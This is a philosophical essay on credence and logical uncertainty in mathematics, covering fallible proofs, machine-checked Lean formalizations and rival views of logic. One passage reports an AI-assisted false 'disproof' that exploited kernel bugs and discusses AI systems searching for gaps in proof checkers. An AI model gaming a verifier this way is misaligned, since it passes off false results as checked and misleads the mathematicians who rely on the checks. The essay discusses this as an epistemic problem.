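The theory of logical inductors assumes that the deductive process makes no mistakes, so every sentence on an inductor's list of theorems really is a theorem. Mathematicians have no such guarantee, because someone who reads a proof carefully and finds nothing wrong may still have missed an error.

Whether a theorem is true is a different question from whether a particular text proves it. A child who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both 6s gets 1/4, which is correct, but the crossing out proves nothing. A mistake in a proof shows that the text doesn't prove the theorem, but it may only slightly change how confident we should be that the theorem is true.

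David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that the rules of mathematics are infallible but people can make mistakes in applying them, so in practice "all knowledge degenerates into probability". A mathematician trusts a new proof more each time he goes through it, more again when his friends approve of it, and most of all when the learned world accepts it. Hume thought this confidence grows in the same way as confidence in an experiment that keeps giving the same result. He argued that even short sums are not perfectly certain, because a long addition consists of many short ones. If each short one were perfectly certain, the total would be too, and merchants would not need elaborate bookkeeping to catch their errors.

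Hume then tried to show that the doubt left after checking must grow until no belief remains. If you think you are right nine times in ten, you may be wrong about that estimate, and also about how likely it is to be wrong. Each new doubt seems to lower your confidence further. This second argument is much weaker. You might be more reliable than you think, so doubts about an estimate need not lower it. Even if every doubt did lower it, the reductions could shrink quickly. For example, reductions of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on add up to less than 0.112, which would leave most of your original confidence.

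### Two hundred steps

Suppose that a proof has 200 steps, and that each has a 0.0005 chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is

$$0.9995^{200} \approx 0.905.$$

A reader who would bet on any single step at odds of 1,999 to 1 should therefore be only about 90% confident that the whole proof is free of errors. On Hacking's account, learning a proof rules out situations you had considered possible, but this reader can't yet rule them out completely. The reader's credence in the theorem should be higher, because a flawed proof can still have a true conclusion. If nine in ten flawed proofs do, that credence should be about 0.905 + 0.9 × 0.095, or 99%.

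The 90% depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Errors often have a common cause, as when an author misunderstands a definition and misuses it ten times. Suppose the 200 steps form 20 groups of ten, the steps in each group are either all right or all wrong, and each group has a 0.0005 chance of being wrong. Each step is as likely to be wrong as before, but the chance of a perfect proof is now $0.9995^{20}$, or 99%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer proofs.

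A second reader also changes the figure. Go back to independent steps, and suppose that the second reader would notice the problem in nine out of ten flawed proofs and never objects to a good one. If she finds nothing wrong, the chance that the proof is free of errors rises to

$$\frac{0.905}{0.905 + 0.1 \times 0.095} \approx 0.99.$$

A third reader of the same kind would raise it to 99.9%. But this assumes that the readers miss different things. Suppose half of all flawed proofs contain an error that all these readers would miss, perhaps because they learned the subject from the same textbook. One extra check then raises the figure only to 94.5%, and no number of further checks can take it above 95%. After the first few checks, a reader who works differently is more useful than another who works the same way.

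### The enormous theorem

The classification of finite simple groups is a good test of these ideas. A group is a collection of transformations that you can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification is the theorem that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

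If each page had a one in a thousand chance of containing an error, independently of the rest, the chance of all 15,000 pages being free of errors would be less than one in three million. So nobody should have believed the published text was flawless. Group theorists were still very confident of the theorem.

In October 2026 the AI company Axiom Math finished translating the whole proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and conditions an author forgot to state. Axiom also had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record.

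The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps to show that the list of finite simple groups is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof depends on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and the formal version proves it by a different route, according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

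For forty years, anyone who was certain that the published text proved the classification was mistaken, even though the classification was correct. People who were confident of the classification itself presumably had evidence beyond the text. They had used the list for decades, and a missing group would probably have caused problems somewhere. Mistakes by people who understand a subject can also usually be repaired.

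### Taking a proof in

A reader can check a proof only if they can take it in. Wittgenstein held that an argument must be surveyable to count as a proof, meaning that a person can reproduce it exactly and tell for certain whether the copy is the same proof. This fits the idea that accepting a proof means adopting a rule, since people can use a pattern as a standard only if they can recognise it.

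Wittgenstein used the requirement against Russell, who had tried to found arithmetic on logic. If we wrote every number as a row of strokes, a proof that 26 × 23 = 598 would contain a row of 598 strokes, which nobody can tell at a glance from a row of 599. We would have to count them, and if the result disagreed with the ordinary multiplication, we would blame the counting. Translating a calculation into a more basic notation can therefore make it less convincing, and Wittgenstein doubted that the calculation's certainty came from the translation.

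David Hilbert, who wanted to prove that mathematics is consistent, also demanded surveyability, but in a different sense. He treated formal proofs as finite arrangements of signs, and thought that reasoning about them was safe because we can survey such signs completely in all their parts. This requirement concerns the type of object a proof is rather than its length, so a formal proof with $10^{100}$ lines is still a finite arrangement of signs, though no one could read it. It would not count as a proof by Wittgenstein's standard, because he was interested in what people can actually do with a proof.

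### The four-colour theorem

The difference began to matter in practice in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Alfred Kempe had published a proof in 1879, but no one found the mistake in it for eleven years.

Appel and Haken argued roughly as follows. Suppose some map needs five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. It must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of countries. Each arrangement can be replaced by a smaller one so that any four-colouring of the smaller map leads to a four-colouring of the original. The smaller map has a four-colouring, because the original is the smallest map without one. So the original has one too, which is a contradiction. A computer checked the arrangements one at a time, which took over a thousand hours, and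 no human could repeat the work.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by "proof". People had expected proofs to be convincing, surveyable and open to formalisation, and this one was not surveyable. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. We have better evidence for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but it is evidence about how machines behave. He concluded that the theorem rests partly on an experiment, and that mathematics had become partly empirical.

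Paul Teller replied that surveyability helps us check that something is a proof but is no part of what makes it one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that any proof containing a calculation depends on somebody having calculated correctly, so the empirical element was not new. Tyler Burge later argued that we can be entitled to rely on a computer, as we are on another person's word, without making evidence about the machine part of our justification for the theorem.

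Tymoczko seems to be right that our confidence in Appel and Haken's proof depends on facts about a machine. But Hume had already shown that our confidence in any long proof depends on facts about whoever checked it. It does not follow that the theorem itself is an empirical claim, any more than 26 × 23 = 598 becomes one when an accountant checks it.

### Checking by machine

Appel and Haken used a computer to do part of the mathematics, whereas a proof assistant such as Lean checks the logic of the entire argument. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees would say only that they were 99% sure of the proof, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta*. In 2003, Hales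 announced a project to check the proof using proof assistants, which he finished in 2014.

In Lean, a large outer layer of software translates what a person or an AI system writes into a very simple language, and a small program called the kernel checks the translation step by step. If the kernel works, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic relied on this in November 2026, when he used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of the primes. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, describes this as too much for any human to digest.

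Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog about formal proof, had explained what such a check is worth. Buzzard's four questions are:

1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Xataka reports that a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed several checks. Alpöge did not write the formal statement, which takes one line and was already in Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. A separate tool confirmed that the code proves that statement, and every available kernel accepted the proof. Nobody had to follow the proof to establish any of this. Andrew Sutherland, who carried out checks at MIT, put the chance of something being wrong at approximately zero.

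The hardest question to hand over to a machine is whether the formal statement means what we intend. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which is to find a rigorous foundation for equations that particle physicists use every day. Five physicists compared the formal statement with the problem and said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language.

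In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that the Lean kernel accepted because of a bug. An independently written checker called nanoda had also accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the version of nanoda used had an unrelated bug. He concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof had to exploit two different bugs. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is less convinced, and knows of no case in which a second checker caught an error that the first had let through.

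The case is a problem for the calculation about second readers. The two bugs were unrelated, so hardly any proofs with random errors would trigger both. But the errors are not random when an AI system searches for anything the checkers will accept, and it may find a gap in each. The chance of a false proof passing then depends on both the number of bugs and how hard someone searches.

Lean's developers have responded with more kernels, including one with a proof that it is consistent. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the official kernel checked that proof, which also assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. So there is always something further to doubt, as Hume said, but the new doubts are much smaller than the old ones, because a programming mistake in a kernel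 is far more likely than an inconsistency in set theory.

How much a successful check should change someone's mind depends on what they already believed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete, 13-million-line formal proof of the theorem in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. That seems fair, since number theorists had accepted Wiles's corrected proof for decades. If someone offered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is still a well-supported conjecture, a successful check would be almost our only reason to consider it proved.

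### What a correct proof may lack

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have "epistemic value", meaning that the proof does what mathematicians want proofs to do. They are arguing against the common view that an ordinary proof is good because somebody could in principle turn it into a formal one.

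Correctness is not sufficient, because a computer could print correct proofs of pointless statements forever. Even when a theorem is interesting, mathematicians want to know why it is true, and they can't learn that from a proof no one can understand. William Thurston, whom Weatherall and Wolfson quote, thought the four-colour theorem caused controversy because people wanted to understand it, not because many seriously doubted it.

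The claim that correctness is not *necessary* is harder to defend, because Weatherall and Wolfson don't offer an accepted proof that no formal system could capture. They doubt that anyone could offer one, since logicians would design a new system to fit it. They argue instead that no particular system is required. Gerhard Gentzen, for example, proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic by methods that Peano arithmetic does not contain. They also point to fruitful mistakes. Henri Poincaré made a false claim about three-dimensional spaces, and correcting it led him to the Poincaré conjecture, which inspired a century of work in topology.

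These examples show that a failed proof can be extremely valuable, but not that it is a good reason to believe its conclusion. Poincaré's claim was false, even though it led to a lot of mathematics. Correctness matters much more to what credence we should have in a theorem than to Weatherall and Wolfson's question. They also observe that mathematicians almost never settle disputes by formalising a proof. That was a fair description for most of the twentieth century, but Hales formalised his proof because referees could not certify it, and in 2020 Peter Scholze asked for a machine check of a theorem of his own because he was not quite sure of it.

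Weatherall and Wolfson's most original suggestion is that logic is a mathematical model of what mathematicians do, as a theory of gravity is a model of how planets move. When Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions, the error was in the theory. Likewise, if mathematicians came to accept a proof that no known system could formalise, logicians would look for a better system. On this view, passing Lean's check is very good evidence that a proof is correct, but it isn't what makes the proof correct. Yet when the 1986 argument failed in Lean, nobody concluded that Lean was a poor model of group theory. Weatherall and Wolfson could reply that Axiom had found counterexamples, which would have refuted the argument by anyone's standards.

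Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a related complaint in a September 2026 statement, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they regard solving problems as only a "tool and proxy" for understanding, and fear that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could damage the subject. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, because people could hardly do it without them. Other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying the solution until students could learn it.

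Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), that ideas of understanding and valid proof have changed before, and that the classification of finite simple groups was already too much for any one person to absorb fully. This is true, but every part of the classification had an author who understood it, whereas a 17-million-line proof can exist without anyone having understood any particular part.

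### Proofs that nobody has followed

On the spectator conception, the Riemann hypothesis was true all along, and in November 2026 people found out that it was. The fact is the same whether a person or a machine discovered it first. But Hardy compared giving a proof to pointing out a peak so that somebody else could see it, and here nobody has seen the peak. We only have an excellent surveyor's report. A realist can accept this, but it means that a proof is no longer special as a source of certainty, since the word of a reliable enough oracle would justify as much certainty.

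It is much less clear what Wittgenstein should say. If a program now reported a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians would look for a mistake in the program, as people do when they have adopted a rule. But they would probably also look for a bug in Lean, as they did with the Collatz "disproof". Nobody keeps 26 × 23 = 598 under review like this. People who keep believing the theorem because Lean is reliable are treating it as a very well-supported belief about what a procedure yields, which Wittgenstein distinguished from a rule. The proof also hasn't guided anyone from old rules to a new one, because nobody has followed it.

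A defender of Wittgenstein could reply that we already accept products from a calculator without surveying the multiplication, though we know how to multiply and could work through a product of moderate size ourselves. A person could check any single line of the Riemann proof, and computers can reproduce the whole file exactly, so the proof meets part of Wittgenstein's requirement. That is enough if a proof only has to be surveyable one step at a time, but he seems to have meant that it must be surveyable as a whole.

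Not everyone who rejects realism has this problem. Landsman and Singh (2025), in *Is mathematics like a game?*, hold that a theorem does not describe an independent reality, and that the only truth involved is that the sentence follows from the premises by the rules of a given system. They think even people who reject a system should agree about what is a theorem in it. If they are right, the kernels' check established everything there was to establish about the Riemann hypothesis, even though nobody followed the proof. Wittgenstein has the problem because he ties a proof so closely to what people do with it.

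Mathematicians may eventually rework the proof into one a graduate student can learn. Wittgenstein could then more plausibly say that they had adopted a rule, but he would apparently have to say that the hypothesis became necessary only then, years after everyone had started relying on it. For the realist, only people's understanding would change.

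## What each view implies for belief in unproven claims

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann used in 1859 to study the primes. It states that zeta equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2, as IBTimes' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains. Computers had located trillions of these zeros without finding an exception long before anyone had a proof. Most mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

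Suppose a number theorist had a credence of 0.9 in the hypothesis in 2025. Alpöge published the proof on 20 November 2026, and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that two groups of Lean specialists announced their "full confidence" in it the next day. Her credence seems nearly right, but the rival views of logic disagree about what it was nearly right about. They also disagree about whether her credences in the hypothesis and its negation had to add up to 1, whether the proof gave her new evidence or changed the question, and whether she may now be completely certain.

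### Scoring a credence against the truth

For a realist, the hypothesis was true in 2025. The number theorist's squared penalty was therefore already $(1 - 0.9)^2 = 0.01$, and that of a colleague with a credence of 0.5 was 0.25, though nobody could calculate either yet. The proof gave them both evidence about a question whose answer had not changed.

Realists also have a good reason to make the two credences add up to 1. Suppose someone gives 0.9 to the hypothesis and only 0.05 to its negation. Raising both numbers by 0.025 lowers the total penalty from 0.0125 to 0.01125 if the hypothesis is true, and from 1.7125 to 1.71125 if it is false. The new credences are therefore more accurate either way. This argument assumes that exactly one of the two statements is true. Corey Dethier objects that if a concern for truth alone justified considering only situations that obey classical logic, it would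 also require us to be certain of every necessary truth, including those discovered by observation, such as that water is H₂O.

High credence in a conjecture can also lead to a large penalty. The exponential time hypothesis says, roughly, that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Port, in *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi*, writes that computer scientists had believed it for a quarter of a century and had used it in perhaps thousands of papers. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Anyone who had given it a credence of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.81. Over a large collection of conjectures, always answering 0.9 scores better than always answering 0.5 only if more than 70% of them are true.

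The refutation should also have lowered people's confidence that P ≠ NP, which the exponential time hypothesis would have implied. Suppose someone had a credence of 0.97 in P ≠ NP and 0.9 in the exponential time hypothesis. They then had a credence of 0.1 that the hypothesis was false, and 0.07 that it was false but P ≠ NP was still true. The refutation should have lowered their credence in P ≠ NP to 0.07/0.1, or 0.7. If it hardly changed someone's mind, that person was presumably much less sure of the exponential time hypothesis to begin with. If their credence in the hypothesis had started at 0.5, for example, their credence in P ≠ NP would have dropped only from 0.97 to 0.94.

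Even if a mathematical fact is necessary, people still have to discover it, and an unchecked proof leaves room for doubt, so realism does not entitle anyone to a credence of 1. Before the Lean groups reported, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put the chance that Alpöge's proof was correct at 98 to 99%, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). The machine checks removed most of the remaining doubt, but a realist can consistently hold a credence slightly below 1.

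### Truth that depends on proof

Intuitionists tie truth to proof, so they have less reason to accept that a truth which nobody had proved was already fixing people's scores in 2025. Weatherson (2003), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, shows how to adapt probability theory to their logic. The axioms leave a gap for whichever logic you accept:

1. A statement that entails everything has probability 0.
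2. A logical truth has probability 1.
3. If A entails B, then $P(A) \le P(B)$.
4. $P(A) + P(B) = P(A \text{ or } B) + P(A \text{ and } B)$.

With classical logic, these are equivalent to the standard axioms. With intuitionistic logic, "A and not A" still has probability 0, but "A or not A" is no longer a logical truth and can have a probability below 1. If we put "not A" for B in the fourth axiom, we get

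$$P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = P(A \text{ or not } A),$$

so the two credences can add up to less than 1.

This is less strange if we think about bets. Weatherson considers tickets on whether a man committed a murder. Each ticket pays a dollar plus interest, so the delay costs the buyer nothing, but it pays only when somebody finds out the answer. Since people may never find out, it can be sensible to offer less than 50 cents each for a ticket on his guilt and a ticket on his innocence. A bookie who buys both at those prices has no guaranteed profit, because possibly neither will ever pay.

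The same applies to the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose that in 2025 someone thought there was a 0.6 chance that people would eventually prove it, a 0.02 chance that they would refute it, and a 0.38 chance that they would never do either. A ticket on the hypothesis would be worth 60 cents, and a ticket on its negation 2 cents. A ticket on "the Riemann hypothesis is true or it is not" would be worth 62 cents, because Weatherson counts a bet on "A or B" as won only when someone has won a bet on A or a bet on B.

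A realist could pay the same prices for bets as an intuitionist. The number theorist's credence of 0.9 might consist of 0.6 for "true, and someone will prove it" and 0.3 for "true, but nobody ever will". The other 0.1 might be 0.02 for "false, and someone will refute it" and 0.08 for "false, but nobody ever will". The realist and the intuitionist would then agree about every bet that anyone could settle, but disagree about whether the remaining 0.38 was credence in anything. Weatherson takes the point about betting from Gilbert Harman, who thought it would be a mistake to conclude that we should adopt intuitionistic probability. Harman objected to basing the meaning of logical words on probability.

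A more general account of accuracy can cover both views. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, suggests using 1 for truth and 0 for falsity because those are the credences an omniscient person should have. Rational credences are then weighted averages of the numbers such a person might assign, and *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics* (2012) extends the accuracy argument to this case. For the realist, the possible pairs for a claim and its negation are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every weighted average of these adds up to 1. An intuitionist can add the pair (0, 0) if they think that neither a claim nor its negation is true when nobody ever settles the claim. Weights of 0.6, 0.02 and 0.38 on the three pairs then give credences of 0.6 in the claim and 0.02 in its negation.

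Many intuitionists say instead that a claim is true if a proof *could* be found, even if nobody finds it. This makes it easier to say that the number theorist was right in 2025, but it also seems to imply that there are facts about undiscovered proofs, which is close to what realists believe.

Adopting intuitionistic logic does not remove logical omniscience either. Intuitionists accept ordinary calculations, so anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic still has to give a credence of 1 or 0 to the claim that the $10^{100}$th digit of π is a 7. An intuitionist who wants to allow a credence of 0.1 needs a further change, such as Hacking's.

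### Predictions about proof, and consequences of rules

If Hacker is right that a proof helps to give a theorem its sense, then on Wittgenstein's view there was nothing definite for the number theorist's credence to match. She could still predict what people would come to accept. On the earlier figures, her credence that they would accept a proof was 0.6, and her credence that they would accept one *if they ever settled the question* was 0.6/0.62, or about 0.97. This is high enough to explain why mathematicians spoke so confidently, and people have since accepted a proof, as she predicted.

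The view that proof makes a mathematical claim true fits less well with how people used the Riemann hypothesis. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, which gives the right answer for every number if a generalised form of the hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof covers that form too. So if a program ran Miller's test correctly in 2025, its answers were already right then and did not become right in November 2026. Wittgenstein could reply that we can check each answer by a separate calculation, without relying on any general fact. That is true, and the intuitionist can say it too. But only the realist can say that a single fact, which already held, explains why the test never went wrong.

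If Wittgenstein is right, a proof also changes what the claim means. Reading a proof is partly like noticing, in Pettigrew's example, that the unfamiliar sentence C means "A or B", so we should not expect our credences before and after reading it to be about exactly the same thing.

But nobody needed to revise the question when the proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived. The one-line formal statement was already in Lean's library, and two people who had bet on it in 2025 could have settled the bet in November 2026 without discussing what they had meant. Perhaps they were betting on whether a proof checker would ever accept a proof of that statement. Even so, the proof gave them ordinary evidence about that question without changing it.

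A Wittgensteinian can allow complete certainty but does not treat it as the highest degree of evidential support. People who treat 26 × 23 = 598 as a rule do not assign it a probability, just as chess players do not assign one to the rule for how bishops move. A credence slightly below 1 still seems appropriate for a theorem that people accept only because they trust a checker.

Conventionalists can handle open questions more easily if they accept that our rules have consequences before anyone derives them. They can then score a credence of 0.9 as realists do, make their credences in A and "not A" add up to 1, and treat a proof as evidence about what follows from the rules. They can also be certain of simple logical truths such as "if it is raining, it is raining". They differ from realists mainly on questions the rules do not settle, such as the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms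 neither prove nor refute. For a conventionalist, a credence in it could only be about which axiom people will add, or which one it would be best to add.

### Spreading credence over several logics

Anyone who agrees with Quine that we could revise even the laws of logic should presumably not give those laws a credence of 1, since new evidence could never lower a credence of 1. What they should do instead is less obvious.

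Williams, in *Rational Illogicality*, describes two people who disagree about whether "A or not A" holds for the liar sentence. Ada thinks the sentence is an exception and completely rejects this instance of the law. Beth keeps classical logic and is certain of the instance. Suppose you find both arguments persuasive and give it a credence of 0.5. If rationality requires people to follow the correct logic, Ada and Beth would both call you irrational, since Ada thinks your credence should be 0 and Beth thinks it should be 1. You are sure one of them is right, so you would have to agree that you are irrational.

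Williams concludes that rationality requires our credences to be a weighted average over the possibilities we are open to, including ones where the wrong logic holds. It does not require us to follow the correct logic. Pettigrew's norm has the same form, but Williams has in mind people who don't know which logic is correct.

The requirement still rules out some credences. Williams imagines Sally, who has read McGee's counterexample to modus ponens but is 80% confident that the rule is valid. She is certain of A, and becomes certain that if A then C. She cannot keep a credence of 0.5 in C, because C is true in every situation where modus ponens holds, and she gives those situations a total credence of 0.8. A requirement that applied only to people who *know* that modus ponens is valid would not constrain Sally.

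Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, work out what happens to someone who is unsure whether classical or intuitionistic logic is correct. They treat the two logics like rival scientific theories and average the credences that go with each. Suppose that in 2025 someone gave classical logic a weight of 0.95 and intuitionistic logic a weight of 0.05:

| | Classical (0.95) | Intuitionistic (0.05) | Average |
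|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.885 |
| Its negation | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.096 |
| One or the other | 1 | 0.62 | 0.981 |

The averages add up to 0.981, which breaks the classical rule, but they satisfy all four intuitionistic axioms. Jehle and Weatherson prove that such averages always satisfy these axioms, however small the weight on intuitionistic logic. This is because every classical probability function also satisfies the axioms, and averaging preserves them. Still, a person who is nearly sure of classical logic can't adopt just any intuitionistic credences. With a weight of 0.95 on classical logic, for example, their credence in "A or not A" must be at least 0.95.

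The result depends on which rival logics we consider. If we also gave some weight to a logic in which certain contradictions are true, even "A and not A" could have a credence above 0. Someone who took every proposed logic seriously might have few fixed rules left.

The averaging also requires a choice of logic. The weights of 0.95 and 0.05 add up to 1 because the person is sure that one of the two logics is correct, but an intuitionist will ask what justifies that assumption. Williams points out that Brouwer's fixed-point theorem is needed to prove that irrational credences are always less accurate than some alternative. The standard proof of that theorem shows that a fixed point exists without giving a way to find it, and intuitionists do not accept such proofs. So a person who is open to intuitionism may have credences that are irrational according to the theory, but have no argument they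 trust that shows this.

Williams accepts this consequence. The theory describes which patterns of belief let us use our ordinary methods for handling uncertainty, and a person's beliefs may lack such a pattern without the person being able to tell. A Quinean can add that we always have to start from the theory we have. These are fair replies, but they mean that nobody can choose between logics by calculating an average without already assuming some logic.

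### Three claims compared

The claims about π, P ≠ NP and the continuum hypothesis show how much the choice of view matters. The table below gives a credence in each claim, followed by a credence in its negation. The 0.96 for P ≠ NP is Scott Aaronson's. The 0.1 for the digit of π assumes that we allow for people who have not calculated it. The other figures are illustrative.

| | $10^{100}$th digit of π is a 7 | P ≠ NP | Continuum hypothesis |
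|---|---|---|---|
| Realist, one universe of sets | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.96, 0.04 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Realist, many universes of sets | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.96, 0.04 | 0, 0 |
| Intuitionist | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.01 | 0, 0 |
| Wittgensteinian, supposing someone settles it | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.99, 0.01 | a forecast about axioms |
| Conventionalist | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.96, 0.04 | none until we add an axiom |
| Quinean, 5% on intuitionism | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.952, 0.0385 | 0.285, 0.665 |

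Everybody can agree about the digit, because they all accept that a finite calculation would settle it and nobody has a reason to favour one digit over another. The case is slightly awkward for intuitionists, who accept "it is a 7 or it is not" because a method for finding out exists, even though hardly anyone expects people ever to use it. If we valued a ticket that pays when the digit is shown to be a 7, and another that pays when it is shown not to be, by the chance that they will pay, both would be nearly worthless. So even intuitionists can reach very different credences depending on whether they consider what someone could find out or what someone will find out.

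For P ≠ NP, the numbers differ partly because they are probabilities of different things. The intuitionist's 0.8 is the chance that a proof will eventually be found, and a realist might well agree with it. The disagreement would be clearer if we learned that P ≠ NP is undecidable from any axioms mathematicians will ever accept. A realist could remain 96% confident that no fast method exists. Intuitionists who tie truth to the proofs people can obtain would have to lower their credence nearly to 0, and a Wittgensteinian would have no verdict left to predict.

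The views differ most on the continuum hypothesis, though two of them lead to the same numbers for opposite reasons. The intuitionist's zeros rest on the assumption that truth requires a proof from the standard axioms. Neither the hypothesis nor its negation has such a proof, so "the hypothesis is true or it is not" also gets 0. Many intuitionists reject those axioms or do not tie proof to any one system, so they might answer differently.

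The realist who believes in many universes thinks this "either-or" sentence is true in all of them, so gives it a credence of 1. But neither half is true in all of them, so if truth means truth in every universe, each half gets a credence of 0. This breaks Weatherson's fourth axiom, so it is a more radical change to probability theory than the intuitionist's. Williams discusses the same pattern with a colour swatch on the border between red and orange. Some philosophers think "it is red or it is not red" is true of the swatch, but neither half is.

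### Believing a claim and expecting a proof

Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP, but disagree about how soon anyone will prove it. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Aaronson, after the run of AI results in November 2026, felt for the first time that a proof might not be far away. Fortnow, in a December 2026 blog post, "Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown", stood by an old prediction that he would not live to see a proof by a human or a machine.

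We can represent a disagreement like this with two numbers for each person. One person might have a credence of 0.96 in P ≠ NP and 0.7 in "somebody will prove it by 2040", while another has 0.96 and 0.05. Both are coherent. The second number just can't exceed the first, since nobody can prove something false.

Evidence can affect the forecast that P ≠ NP will be proved by 2040 without much affecting credence in P ≠ NP itself. If someone showed that all the known methods must fail, we should become less confident of a proof by 2040, but we would have little reason to doubt that P ≠ NP. A promising new method should raise the forecast, again without much effect on credence in the claim. A proof that VP ≠ VNP would plausibly support both, because it would confirm a closely related claim and might supply useful techniques.

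Confidence that the Riemann hypothesis was true could differ greatly from confidence that a proof was near. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's remark that, a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected one in 2035. They were wrong about the date by nine years, but that doesn't show they were wrong about whether the hypothesis was true. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, told Hindustan Times that he had never thought he would live to see a proof even of the weaker "quasi-Riemann" hypothesis. OpenAI announced such a proof in October.

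Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that Aaronson now presumes that proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic are correct unless he hears otherwise, because they come with Lean certificates. This policy could make him almost certain of a theorem he had previously doubted, but it wouldn't help him predict when the next proof will arrive.

Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) separates the formal conjecture from the informal question of what computers can do in practice, and suggests that AI already gives us most of the benefits people hoped for from P = NP. So someone could be very confident that P ≠ NP and still expect computers to solve most of the hard problems that matter to us.

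### If the digit had been even

A credence is not enough to answer what *would* have happened if a logical fact had been different. This question matters in a version of counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov published in 2009. The original puzzle uses an ordinary coin, while this version uses the $10^{100}$th digit of π as a "logical coin". Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* gives 0.5 as the intuitive probability that this digit is odd.

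Suppose that a very reliable predictor has worked out the digit and makes you an offer:

- If the digit is odd, the predictor asks you for $100.
- If it is even, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 had it been odd.

Before you know the digit, a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying would be the better policy even if your credence that the digit is even were only 1%. If you could sign a contract to pay, you should sign it, and you can reach this conclusion without deciding whether realism is true.

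Now suppose that you signed nothing, and the predictor proves to you that the digit is odd. You can keep your $100 or hand it over. With an ordinary coin, you could say that it might have landed the other way, and that being the kind of person who pays would then have earned you $10,000. You can't say this about the digit, because if it is odd, it could not have been even.

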